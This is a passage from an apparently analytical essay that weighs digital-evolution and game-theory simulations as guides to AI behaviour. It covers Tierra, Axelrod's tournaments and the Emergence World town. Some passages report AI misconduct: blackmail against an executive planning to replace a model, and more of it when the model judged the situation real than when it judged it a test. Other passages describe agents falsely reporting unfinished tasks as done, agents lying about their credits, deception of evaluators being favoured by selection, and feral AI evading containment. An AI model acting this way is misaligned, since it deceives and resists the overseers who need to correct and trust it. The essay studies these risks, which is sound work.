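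Parasites in Avida live inside other programs and use their hosts' processor time. A parasite can infect a host if the two perform at least one task in common. For example, a parasite that computes AND can infect any host that computes AND. A mutant host that computes only OR is immune to that parasite, but as such hosts spread, parasites that compute OR gain an advantage. Hosts that perform more tasks, or more complex ones, to resist parasites need longer programs, which are slower to copy. According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and colleagues draw on experiments of this kind in which conflict between hosts and parasites repeatedly drove the evolution of more complex functions.

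The experimenters supply the rule for infection, so these experiments show what follows once parasitism exists, but they are not evidence that it arises by itself. The same is true of predators in Avida. In *From Cues to Signals*, a study of how prey evolve warning signals and mimicry, the researchers supplied an attack instruction that programs could acquire by mutation. Evolution then determined which programs attacked, when they attacked and how their prey responded.

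Researchers can also restart these worlds many times from the same point. As Fortuna and colleagues note, this lets them measure how much of an outcome depends on chance, which is hard to do with natural ecosystems and will be impossible with the world's AI systems.

### Whether similar pressures produce similar functions

Hendrycks answers the worry that nobody knows how future AI will work by pointing out that people predicted eclipses without fully understanding gravity, and formed the theory of evolution long before they knew about DNA. The eclipse comparison is less helpful than it looks, because astronomers had long records of the same sun and moon whose movements they were predicting, whereas a researcher with a simulation has records of the simulated systems rather than the future AI.

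Better support is that the same relationships recur in very different systems. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, a review of both natural and artificial life, treats the parasites, hyper-parasites and cooperators in Tierra as a sign that digital and natural worlds share a limited set of possible interactions. The Core War runs, in which different code came to produce somewhat similar results, are weak evidence for the same conclusion.

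Part of the similarity lies in the labels. A parasite in Avida takes processor time from its host. A parasite in Tierra uses its own processor time to run a routine belonging to its host, so the host loses nothing directly, although the two compete for space. Fortuna and colleagues prefer to call the Tierra programs cheaters. Both kinds of program, like a cuckoo, benefit from something another organism has built or done. That description is so general that it will probably apply to some AI systems as well, but a security team would learn little from it about what to expect.

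Another reason the premise about similar functions is the weakest in the argument is that it applies only where the pressures are similar. Lewontin's three conditions guarantee only that there will be some pressure. In the simulated arithmetic market, all three held under both payment rules, yet accuracy rose under one rule and fell under the other.

A mathematical model by Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, shows when the implementation matters. Individuals choose between two actions, and in each generation only one action succeeds. Those who chose the other leave no offspring. If action $a$ succeeds with probability $p$, a lineage grows fastest when a fraction $p$ of its members choose $a$. If a fraction $f$ choose it instead, the lineage loses

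$$p\,\ln(p/f) + (1-p)\,\ln\big((1-p)/(1-f)\big)$$

in expected logarithmic growth per generation. With $p = 0.7$ and an even split, the loss is about 0.082. After ten generations, such a lineage will typically be about 44% as large as one with the best mix.

Lo and Zhao compare three ways of reaching the best mix. In the first, behaviour is fixed at birth and only natural selection changes the population. In the second, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. In the third, they generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. When learning is effective enough, the population that tests variants adapts fastest and the one that relies on selection alone adapts slowest, but all three move toward the same behaviour. This fits the idea that the environment sets the pattern whatever the mechanism. But because the speeds differ, a simulation with one mechanism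 cannot be used to predict when changes will happen in a world with another.

If the agents test their variants against the wrong target, they approach the wrong behaviour instead, and testing more variants gets them there sooner. Natural selection can eventually correct the population, but perhaps only slowly. Until then, the agents' behaviour depends on how somebody chose to evaluate them. The environment in this model also never responds to the agents, so the model does not cover rivals that adapt to each other.

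### Whether digital worlds run out of novelty

A common objection to using digital evolution as a guide is that these worlds produce a burst of new forms and then stop. Ray himself reports evidence for this. In his longest runs, programs with lengths in the eighties dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, then were replaced within one or two million more by programs roughly 400 to 800 instructions long. No run later produced a community of smaller or substantially larger programs, although the longest lasted 2.86 billion executed instructions. More than twenty years later, Fortuna and colleagues still listed as an open question whether such communities have a limit to their richness.

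The same runs also offer a reply, because an observer who stopped watching after 150 million instructions would have concluded that evolution had finished, shortly before the largest change. Even within the later size range, long quiet periods always gave way to rapid change. But even if one quiet period ends after a billion instructions, the next may not.

Kumar and colleagues argue that the game Core War could support an endless arms race because it is Turing-complete, meaning that its programs can in principle carry out any computation. This shows that new strategies exist, but it doesn't guarantee that a search will find them. In their own algorithm, the task changes less with every round.

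Müller and colleagues stress that AI does not have to wait for lucky mutations. According to The Brighter Side of News, they argue that AI systems can draw on public code, combine parts of different models and reason about which change would help, much as bacteria acquire resistance genes from other lineages. This is probably the best reply, because Ray's programs had none of these resources. But it is uncertain how much the resources help. The experiment with 300 successive mutations showed that language models that mutate code can keep returning to a handful of structures. In the model by Lo and Zhao, generating more variants always speeds up adaptation, but on hard problems the gain approaches a limit. Müller and colleagues themselves list open-ended evolution among the thresholds that AI has not yet crossed.

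The objection weakens Clark's forecast more than theirs. Clark expects sustained evolution across many fields, which would require a steady supply of new strategies. But parasites appeared in Tierra almost at once, long before any plateau. If AI systems began to reproduce freely, cheats could still spread widely among them even if new strategies soon stopped appearing.

### Simulation when real data are scarce

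There is also a practical argument for simulation that does not depend on any theory of evolution. A company that wants to know how its agents will fare against those of other developers has little data when the other agents are new, and their developers may replace them before it can collect enough. Some developers will also avoid making their agents predictable, since a competitor could exploit a negotiating agent whose next offer it can foresee. The company must then rely on theory, simulation or both. Waiting for real data could also mean waiting for the first serious accident, so Kumar and colleagues recommend looking for dangers in a closed environment before they arise outside it.

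Simulations of AI have an advantage over simulations of epidemics or wars because researchers can run the actual AI agents in them thousands of times, while an epidemiologist has to represent people with simplified stand-ins. The agents' surroundings are still artificial, and making them more realistic, for instance by giving the agents internet access, makes the experiment less safe.

Data are plentiful in some areas. Trading programs and the systems that select social media posts already operate in public markets and feeds that produce enormous records. Their developers have strong reasons to train on those records, because markets and feeds are hard to simulate. Where data are scarce, forecasts from simulations are needed more but are also harder to trust, because nobody can check them against real events.

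A simulation doesn't have to be as accurate to help justify precautions as it does to support a forecast. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They argue that governments should act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, since some experts consider the collapse of human society possible. On that reasoning, Tierra's parasites could help justify controls on self-copying AI by showing only that unplanned exploitation is possible, whereas Clark's forecast of what the world will look like needs evidence that the outcome is likely.

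## The case that real AI systems are bred, not left to evolve

Dairy herds and wild cattle both meet Lewontin's three conditions, so the argument from selection applies to both. Maarten Boudry's fullest objection to that argument is *The Selfish Machine?*, a 2025 article in *Philosophical Studies* written with Simon Friederich, a philosopher at the University of Groningen. Boudry and Friederich grant Hendrycks that AI systems also meet the conditions, but deny that this is a reason to expect selfish AI. Selection tends to produce selfish creatures when nobody directs it, and so far people have directed the selection of AI.

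### Degrees of Darwinian process

Boudry and Friederich build on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum. Beyond them, Godfrey-Smith places populations in an imaginary space, with textbook cases of evolution in one region and doubtful cases elsewhere. The dimensions of this space include:

- how faithfully parents pass on their traits;
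- whether small changes usually have small effects on fitness;
- how far success depends on an individual's own features and how far on luck;
- whether the organism has specialised cells for reproduction.

Most computer viruses are a marginal case of evolution, because they spread at different rates but do not mutate. Empires are another, since they grow and shrink without clear offspring. Core War isn't a textbook case either, because a small change to a warrior's code can reverse the result of a battle.

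Unlike a sparrow, which inherits its genes from two parents, a new AI model may combine ideas from several companies and older projects, so AI lineages can merge as well as branch. Engineers can also replace large parts of a system at once, whereas natural selection mostly works through small changes.

Boudry and Friederich give most weight to how much intelligent agents direct the process. People can direct which variants arise, which ones survive, or both, and the choice of survivors matters more. Some plant breeders bombard genes with radiation to cause random mutations, then keep the plants they like, so the crop still ends up as they want it.

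Without a breeder, selection favours any trait that leads to more copies. Self-preservation and a drive to acquire resources are so common in nature because they do this in almost any environment. But a breeder can discard an animal that bites, even if it is excellent at surviving.

### Dogs, cats and chatbots

Biologists usually define domestication by human control over reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this definition, because most of them choose their own mates. Animals that escape human control and breed on their own have gone feral.

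Aggression may help a wild animal win food and mates, but people are likely to kill a dog that attacks someone or keep it from breeding. As a result, many breeds have become meek and obedient. Lewontin's conditions hold in both populations, but in the Price equation, aggression can have a positive covariance with the number of offspring in the wild population and a negative one in the domesticated population.

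Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich would call those systems domesticated too, because the word means that the result depends on what the breeders want, not that it is safe.

They object that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. Hendrycks writes that evolutionary forces will influence which AI systems succeed even though humans oversee development. That may well be true, but it doesn't establish which traits will succeed.

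So far, people have decided which AI systems to build, release and retire. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making altered copies of itself and competing with other models. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich and predicts that selection for usefulness will make AI systems sycophantic, slavishly pleasing users rather than trying to dominate people. On this view, the danger is that a chatbot will confirm people's unrealistic beliefs and make them more extreme.

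### Which scenario the simulations model

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make nearly the same distinction between breeder scenarios and ecosystem scenarios. They add that some current techniques are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that picks a coding agent from an archive and has a language model write a new version. It then tests that version on benchmarks. The agents' improved coding skill helps produce later versions.

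Boudry disagrees in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of a commentary published in *PNAS* in July 2026. Boudry counts the machine as a case of breeding because people chose the benchmarks, and an agent's scores on them largely determine whether it has offspring. The benchmarks test whether an agent can fix software bugs and solve coding problems. The same reasoning can be applied to other populations.

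| Population | Source of new variants | What decides which variants leave copies |
|---|---|---|
| Pedigree dogs | Mutation and planned matings | Breeders' preferences |
| Commercial AI models | Engineers' redesign and retraining | Developers' decisions, then customers' choices |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A language model rewriting agents | Scores on benchmarks that people chose |
| Digital Red Queen (Core War) | A language model rewriting warriors | Survival in battle, under a formula that people wrote |
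| Tierra | Random errors | Success at self-copying before removal |

Tierra models the ecosystem scenario. If today's AI systems fit the breeder scenario instead, Tierra's parasites are evidence about what might happen if people lost control of those systems, but not about the present market.

The Core War loop is closer to breeding, since people wrote its fitness formula and a warrior could not enter the next round on its own. However, a breeder can reject a strong dog for being vicious, whereas the formula scored a warrior only on survival, regardless of its methods.

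Core War's designers and AI companies both breed programs, so the objection to using Core War as a guide becomes that they breed for different purposes. The designers selected programs for outliving opponents, while companies mostly select for usefulness to customers. A finding from Core War is therefore more likely to transfer where people select AI systems for beating rivals, as they do in parts of cybersecurity.

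Two breeders with opposing aims can create an arms race even if no system reproduces by itself. Boudry's example is the decades-long contest between people who write malware and people who defend against it. The domestication argument therefore weakens predictions of selfish or parasitic AI more than it weakens predictions of Red Queen dynamics.

### What breeders can miss

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that breeding can fail even while people remain in charge. In their reply to the commentary, they write that people will inevitably judge complex AI systems by their "phenotype", or outward traits, and that this limits people's ability to test for rare catastrophic failures. Darwin saw the same limit in farming. "Man can act only on external and visible characters," he wrote, in a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote.

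Suppose a dangerous fault appears in one conversation in a million. A developer who checks 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. If users then have ten million conversations a day with the product, the fault will appear in about ten of them.

Boudry answers that breeders selected for observable traits for thousands of years without understanding genetics. This is true, but as Boudry and Friederich mention, some potato varieties turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. A language model can also have far more identical copies than a dog breed has identical dogs. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models running AI instances as a population and includes the risk that they fail together because they share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), data or hardware.

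Müller and colleagues add that usefulness and controllability conflict. In their original paper, which Boudry quotes, they contrast AI with farm animals. Breeders selected animals for traits that do not affect control, such as the taste of milk, while developers select AI for cognitive capacity, "closing the very gap that enables human control". Boudry points to chess programs, which have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves. The ability to send email, change files and spend money makes an assistant more useful and also makes its mistakes harder to contain.

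One side also argues that an AI system that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfish aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument risks being circular, because it assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. In a properly Darwinian account, deception would have to build up over many generations without the designers managing to select against it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

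A model by Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, suggests one way it could happen. AI programs design their successors, while people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. If $y_m(t)$ is the amount of program $m$ in generation $t$, then the amount of program $n$ in the next generation is

$$y_n(t+1)=\sum_m Q_{nm}\,f_m\,y_m(t)$$

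Here $f_m$ is the computing power that people give to the descendants of program $m$, and $Q_{nm}$ is the probability that $m$ designs program $n$. People control $f$ but not $Q$.

Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model, because every program might design a worse successor. Harris proves that the population concentrates on the highest fitness it can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself.

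Suppose evaluators score programs on how useful they seem and give more computing power to those that score higher. One program earns 8 points for real usefulness. Another earns 6 for real usefulness and 3 for misleading the evaluators, so it gets more. Deception can spread this way even if neither program has a selfish motive. Harris shows more generally that if deception adds to fitness on top of real capability, selection favours both.

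Boudry expects deception to reduce an AI system's fitness, because companies retrain models that deceive and select against the behaviour in later releases. Companies can do this only when they notice the deception. Real evaluators might get better at detecting tricks, however, which can't happen in Harris's model because its fitness function stays fixed.

Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tasks instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for fooling evaluators, but objectivity isn't enough. In the arithmetic market, the charge for each token was objective, and selection under it still drove accuracy down to 10%.

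### If some systems go feral

Müller and colleagues also argue that deceptive agents could gain leverage over people and, eventually, the ability to copy themselves with heritable changes. Uncontrolled evolution would then replace breeding. They think this transition is possible because AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments. Boudry thinks it plausible that self-copying systems will someday get loose, by accident or malice, and supports a ban on releasing them.

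Müller and colleagues disagree with Boudry about how near and how serious that danger is. They warn that incomplete containment would favour the variants best able to evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this but expects a long contest like the one against computer viruses, with tame AI helping to hunt down feral AI. He adds that parasites in nature rarely drive their hosts to extinction. That offers some reassurance about extinction, but much less about the damage a parasite can do before a balance emerges.

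Feral AI would also start with traits that people had bred into it. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay observed that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. Tierra's ancestor had no such traits, because Ray wrote it only to reproduce. A simulation that started with docile, useful agents would therefore better predict how feral AI would behave, although continued blind selection might eventually remove their docility.

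Even a self-improving AI that escaped human control might not evolve blindly. Boudry and Friederich suggest that it could plan its successors according to its own criteria. That could be dangerous, but neither a human-run breeding programme nor a population of random mutants would model it well.

### When markets select among developers

In a mixed case between these scenarios, each company controls its own systems, but no company controls which companies grow. *Darwin's LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that natural selection shapes AI independently of developers' best intentions. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* describes one way this could happen, in which AI instances earn revenue and attention that can support more instances.

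Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can make technology safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures exposed after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many more uses and even its makers do not fully understand it. But they see no reason why either difficulty should favour selfish systems.

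The Price equation can separate selection among developers from changes within each developer's products. Suppose two companies each have 100 agents in use, and some agents say they have finished tasks when they have not. These make up 10% of the agents at the careful company and 50% at the careless one, or 30% overall. Over a year, each company reduces its share of such agents by five percentage points. Customers see more tasks marked as finished at the careless company, so it grows to 300 agents while the careful company stays at 100.

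Now 35% of all the agents have the fault, 5 from the careful company and 135 from the careless one. Breeding against the fault within each company lowered the share by five points, but competition between the companies raised it by ten, so the fault became more common overall.

If customers had noticed the unfinished tasks, the careful company might have grown instead. A false report from an AI agent may go unnoticed for months, whereas an air crash is hard to hide. The mixed case therefore depends heavily on whether buyers can see the traits they are selecting. The agents in the example don't need to want anything or to copy themselves.

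Many people also select AI systems after they leave the developer. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weights model, whose learned numbers are public. Müller and colleagues think this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology", because platforms may select for engagement or the ability to evade filters, and adversaries may select for offensive capability. Boudry compares the people selecting AI to the thousands of breeders who shaped medieval crops and dogs, and expects their different tastes to make AI systems less likely to converge on one kind. When the results are harmful, as with cigarettes designed to be addictive, he blames the people who wanted the profit.

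That comparison helps explain where harm comes from, but it does not make the harm less likely. The point about different tastes matters more for prediction. Every Core War run used the same fitness formula, so if breeders want different things, the weak convergence in those runs is a poor guide to the whole AI market. It may be a better guide within a field where many developers pursue the same target.

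### Telling the scenarios apart

Rana and Singh want regulators to ask of each AI deployment, "Can this system become a lineage?" They propose checking for five properties:

- the ability to create new instances without human action;
- changes to prompts, memory, tools or code that persist and pass to later versions;
- ways of producing variation, such as rewriting or merging models;
- selection through rewards, market performance, survival or the evasion of controls;
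- access to the outside world, for example through cloud computers or robots.

An agent that rewrites its own prompt and memory while working has some of these properties, but it doesn't form an evolving population if it never copies itself. Rana and Singh would bar AI systems from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision, and would require developers to keep lineage records and be able to revoke each variant. These limits are clear, but Rana and Singh do not specify how much variation or inheritance should trigger them.

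Records of which AI systems were derived from which would let researchers measure the mixed case, where developers breed systems and the market selects among them. If a harmful trait became rarer within each developer's products but more common across the industry, market selection would be outweighing the developers' breeding.

To show that AI systems form an ecosystem, investigators would need evidence about how the systems reproduce. If a company withdraws a closed model and every running copy stops, people still control its reproduction. If copies were running on computers whose owners never installed them, that control would have failed, but the system would not necessarily be evolving, since a computer virus can spread this way without changing. Investigators would also need to find variants that passed on their differences without anyone's approval. They could then test for selection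 directly by trying to remove those variants. If the survivors were better at avoiding removal and their descendants inherited that ability, selection would be working against the people trying to control the systems.

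## The case that results reflect the simulation's design

The researcher who designs a simulation decides which moves the competitors can make, how to score each outcome, who takes part, how long a match lasts and what counts as winning. The sceptical view is that these decisions produce most of the result, but for most simulations nobody has tested enough alternative designs to know. The main exception is a pair of computer tournaments from around 1980, which researchers have since rerun in millions of variations.

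### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited academics to submit programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against one another. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but both players score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. When the same players meet many times, however, each can reward or punish the other's earlier choices.

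Fourteen programs entered, and Axelrod added one that moved at random. Each played 200 rounds against every program, including a copy of itself, and the highest total score won. The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. It won again in a second tournament with 63 programs. Axelrod concluded that it helps to be "nice" (never the first to defect), to retaliate, to forgive and to be easy to understand. Many later writers took this as general advice for dealing with other people.

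Tit for Tat can never outscore its opponent in a match. Against a program that always defects, it loses the first round 0–5, then both programs get 1 point in each of the other 199 rounds, for a final score of 199 to 204. It wins tournaments by drawing many matches with high scores, so its success depends on which other programs enter.

*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) re-examines the scores of the first tournament. Tit for Tat averaged 504 points a match, and the runner-up, by Tideman and Chieruzzi, averaged 500. The top eight programs were all nice and scored about 600 against one another, so their order depended largely on how they scored against two of the other programs, which Axelrod called "kingmakers". Against one of these, by Graaskamp, Tit for Tat scored 597 and the runner-up only 310. Without Graaskamp's program, the runner-up would have won by 7,197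 points to 6,971. The other matches would not have changed, since the programs had no information about who else was playing.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code running again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. The table combines their results with those of Rapoport and colleagues and with the recalculation above.

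| Tournament | How Tit for Tat does |
|---|---|
| First, as Axelrod ran it | 1st of 15 |
| First, without Graaskamp's program | 2nd |
| First, with groups of five and a final | Wins 11% of all possible draws |
| First, ranked by matches won | Last |
| First, with only the eight nice programs | In a four-way tie for last |
| Second, repeated 25,000 times | Wins 63% |
| Second, with 1% of moves flipped by accident | Below 10th |
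| Second, with 209 more programs | Below 16th |

The 63% means that a different program could well have won Axelrod's 1980 tournament with the same entrants and rules, because some programs make random choices and he ran the tournament once. Otto Borufsen's program, a more elaborate variant of Tit for Tat, won 31% of the reruns.

A simulation's design can also include mistakes in its code. Danny Champion's program, which finished second in 1980, came twelfth in the reruns. Knight and colleagues found that its code did not reset a counter between matches. They corrected the fault, but it is unclear whether the fault had affected the original result.

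Accidental moves hurt Tit for Tat because it retaliates against every defection. If two copies are cooperating and one defects by accident, they take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3 until another accident interrupts them. At an error rate of 1%, an average match in the second tournament (151 rounds) has about three accidents. Knight and colleagues concede that this test is somewhat unfair, because many entrants would have planned for errors if the rules had mentioned them. But this objection supports the sceptics, because it means that different rules would have attracted different programs.

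The choice of payoffs also affects the results. The values 5, 3, 1 and 0 are conventional, but infinitely many sets of numbers make a prisoner's dilemma. In experiments from the 1960s that Rapoport and colleagues cite, cooperation ranged from 26.8% to 77.4% across seven sets of payoffs. It was lowest when a lone defector gained 50, the other player lost 50, and mutual cooperators gained only 1 each. In a later series of simulated tournaments by Tobias Kretz, different payoffs produced different winners.

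A simulation's settings can also reverse its results when strategies evolve. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, let strategies for the repeated game mutate and compete. The population settled on either cooperation or defection, depending on the mutation rate, how quickly new players replaced old ones and how much the players remembered. A researcher who tried only one mutation rate might have concluded that evolution always leads to cooperation, or that it always leads to defection.

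### What survives a change of design

The best defence of simulation is that some results survive such changes and so deserve more trust. Rapoport and colleagues tried all 756,756 ways of dividing the first tournament into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. The specific forecast that Tit for Tat would win held in only 11% of these tournaments, while the pattern prediction that one of the eight nice programs would win held in 99.7%.

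Knight and colleagues also added new programs to the second tournament, one to four at a time, in every combination. Across these 78.8 million fields, Tit for Tat won between 61% and 85% of the time, depending on how many programs they added. But every field still contained the original 63 programs, whose authors had read about Tit for Tat's first victory. Many had written programs to resemble it or get along with it, and on average the programs cooperated in 75% of moves. The results are therefore weak evidence of how Tit for Tat would do in a field of uncooperative programs.

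With all 209 additions, strategies that an algorithm had trained by playing many matches took most of the top places. They cooperated with other strong programs and exploited weak ones. Similarly, *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* describes a tournament of 176 strategies in which Tit for Tat did not win once in 50,000 repetitions.

Drawing the designs at random is a better test of robustness. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, drew between 3 and 195 strategies from a library, along with a match length, an error rate and a chance of the match ending after each round. They made about 11,400 such draws and ran four kinds of tournament with each. No strategy did well in all four kinds. Trained strategies took most of the top places in standard tournaments, but this was partly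 expected because their developers had trained them against strategies from the same library.

Being nice did not always help either. More cooperative strategies tended to rank higher when matches had a fixed length and no errors, but lower when there were errors. When matches could end at any moment, several winners cooperated much less than the rest of the field. Glynatsi and colleagues therefore replaced some of Axelrod's advice. They recommend being a little envious and adapting to the environment, which in most settings means cooperating about as often as the average player.

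This revised advice is more robust than Axelrod's but less useful to someone who doesn't yet know the environment. A company releasing a negotiating agent can follow "never defect first" from the first day, but it can't match the average rate of cooperation until it has seen how the other agents behave.

Even random draws leave some design choices fixed. Glynatsi and colleagues used Axelrod's payoffs throughout, and their players could only cooperate or defect. They could not walk away or take a dispute to court. The Core War runs have the same limitation, because Kumar and colleagues varied the length of the history but not the model that edited the warriors.

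### Contests with one survivor

Ranking the programs in the first tournament by matches won instead of points put Tit for Tat last, even though the moves were the same. It also meant that one player could do well only if the other lost. Across all the programs, the two rankings were essentially uncorrelated (−0.10). In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, Rapoport and colleagues found a correlation of −0.45, so programs that won more matches tended to score fewer points.

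Core War resembles the ranking by wins because its fitness rule divides a fixed number of points among the surviving warriors, so two warriors can't both gain by leaving each other alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the two players together get 6 points a round if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect.

Most encounters between deployed AI systems will probably be mixed-motive interactions, in which interests partly conflict and partly coincide. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent disagree about the price, but both lose if there is no sale. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues list three ways in which groups of AI systems can fail:

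- **Miscoordination:** agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, like two delivery robots that keep stepping aside in the same direction.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals harm each other or miss a deal that would have suited both.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate when they shouldn't, as when pricing programs keep prices high at customers' expense.

A simulation that allows only one survivor can reproduce conflict but leaves little room for the other two failures. If its programs become better at killing, this is weak evidence that deployed agents will become more hostile, because the rules rewarded only killing. Even in cybersecurity, where two intruders may fight for control of one server, the defender may care more about keeping the server running than about destroying either intruder.

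### A town with an arson tool

One answer to these complaints is to build a richer world and let the agents decide what to do. The company Emergence AI tried this in a simulated town. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of the town, each with ten language-model agents and no human residents. In four copies, all ten agents ran on a single model, with a different model in each copy. The fifth mixed the four models. The copies were otherwise the same, and each ran for 15 days.

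The town has more than 40 locations, including a library, a police station and a town hall where agents can propose laws. A proposal passes with 70% approval and can change the rules, redistribute resources or remove an agent. Agents have to keep earning energy or they die. They act through more than 120 tools, some of which work only in certain places. The rules forbid theft, violence, arson and deception, but the software includes tools for punching, stealing and setting buildings on fire.

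The crime figures below come from Emergence AI's web page *Emergence World*, and the other figures come from Akkil and colleagues. Confirmed deceptions are lies that the researchers could check against the town's records.

| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 4 |
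| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | 352 | 3 | 12 |

The Grok agents all died within about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes but did too little to stay alive, and all died within a week. The Claude agents voted 332 times on 58 proposals and were in favour 98% of the time.

The company's design choices explain why arson was possible, but they can't explain why Gemini's agents committed it and Claude's didn't, because all the agents had the same tools and rules. This comparison between models is the strongest part of the study. Akkil and colleagues say the general outcome was consistent across several runs of each setup, but they report figures from only one run of each. They also used cheaper models instead of each developer's best, and they make no claim about how the models rank.

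As in Axelrod's tournament, the choice of score changes the ranking. The Claude town had the fewest crimes but the most confirmed deceptions. Typically, an agent announced that it had no credits left and begged for one while the records showed that it still had some. The ranking by deceptions also depends on how one counts, because most of the gap between Claude and Grok disappears when deceptions are counted per agent per day. Ten Claude agents lived for 15 days and averaged 0.12 confirmed deceptions per agent per day. Ten Grok agents lived for at most about four days, so their rate was at least 0.10.

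Emergence AI draws a more alarming lesson from the mixed town, that safe agents can "learn" unsafe behaviour from their neighbours, and says that Claude agents took up intimidation and theft there. Akkil and colleagues report that the two Claude agents committed three crimes in 8,168 actions, and their breakdown assigns all three to one agent. Grok's agents changed much more, and for the better, with crimes making up 4.6% of their actions in an all-Grok town and 0.4% in the mixed town. Both changes could be due to the other agents around them, but with two or three agents per model and one reported run, they could also be chance. The count of crimes is also uncertain, since the breakdown adds up to 237 and the web page gives 352.

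The makers nevertheless claim that the town is highly realistic. Akkil and colleagues write that it is "not a sandbox", because the agents receive live news and New York's weather and can use the internet. According to *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, a Live Science news report from September 2026, the makers consider the town the best way to find out how AI can behave in the real world.

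The town's incentives are unrealistic, even with live weather making events less predictable. A company would quickly withdraw an agent that burned down a building, but agents left the town only when they ran out of energy or the other agents voted them out. The study is therefore better evidence about unsupervised agents than about products whose owners answer to customers and the law.

### Checking a simulation against the world

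Larooij and Törnberg reviewed social simulations that use language models in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025). They found that many studies relied only on someone's judgement that the agents' behaviour was believable. Even the most rigorous checks failed to establish that the simulations represented the social systems they were supposed to model. Larooij and Törnberg expect language models to make this old problem worse, partly because it is hard to see why a model acted as it did.

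Believability is a poor test because language models are trained on so many stories about towns, elections and crime that they can portray a mayor convincingly whether or not real agents would ever behave like one.

Emergence World shows how much a basic check can change a simulation's results. Akkil and colleagues had a language model search the logs for deception, then checked the cases it flagged against the records. Of the 28 cases flagged in the mixed town, 12 were confirmed, seven were not deceptions, and the records could not settle the other nine. Some of those seven were truthful reports of thefts and fires. Agents also constantly offered to buy votes, but only two such deals went through across all five towns.

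These checks establish what happened inside the town. To learn whether those results predict anything outside it, researchers would have to compare the town's agents with deployed ones, for example by testing whether models that lie about their credits in the town also lie about their budgets when deployed.

### Agents that know they are in a simulation

Unlike Axelrod's programs, language-model agents can distort the results by recognising that they are being tested and changing their behaviour. The models that Li and colleagues tested did much better than chance at telling test transcripts from real ones, but several other researchers found that awareness of a test had little effect on behaviour.

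Simulations could also make agents seem less harmful than they would be outside them. In a well-known experiment, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave models control of a fictional company's email. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it was being tested. The researchers sorted the runs afterwards and did not control what the model believed, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but with a gap this large, the underestimate could still be serious.

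A simulation can also make agents look more destructive than they would be in reality. Emergence AI reports that Mira, an agent in the mixed town, began treating the human operators as subjects of an experiment and tested whether posts on a billboard could influence them. Other agents worked out that there were other "worlds" and tried to contact them. An agent that thinks of its town as a game may set fire to buildings as readily as a person playing a video game. Mira and one other agent, both running on Gemini, together committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the breakdown for the mixed town. It is impossible to tell from the logs whether Mira would have done the same in a town it believed to be real.

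### A simulated shop and a real one

Shops are one of the few settings where people have run similar agents both in a simulation and in a real business. Andon Labs built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. It orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. In the original study, *Vending-Bench* (2025) by Backlund and Petersson, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for a human who tried it once. Every model failed badly in some runs, often because it got a delivery time wrong and never recovered.

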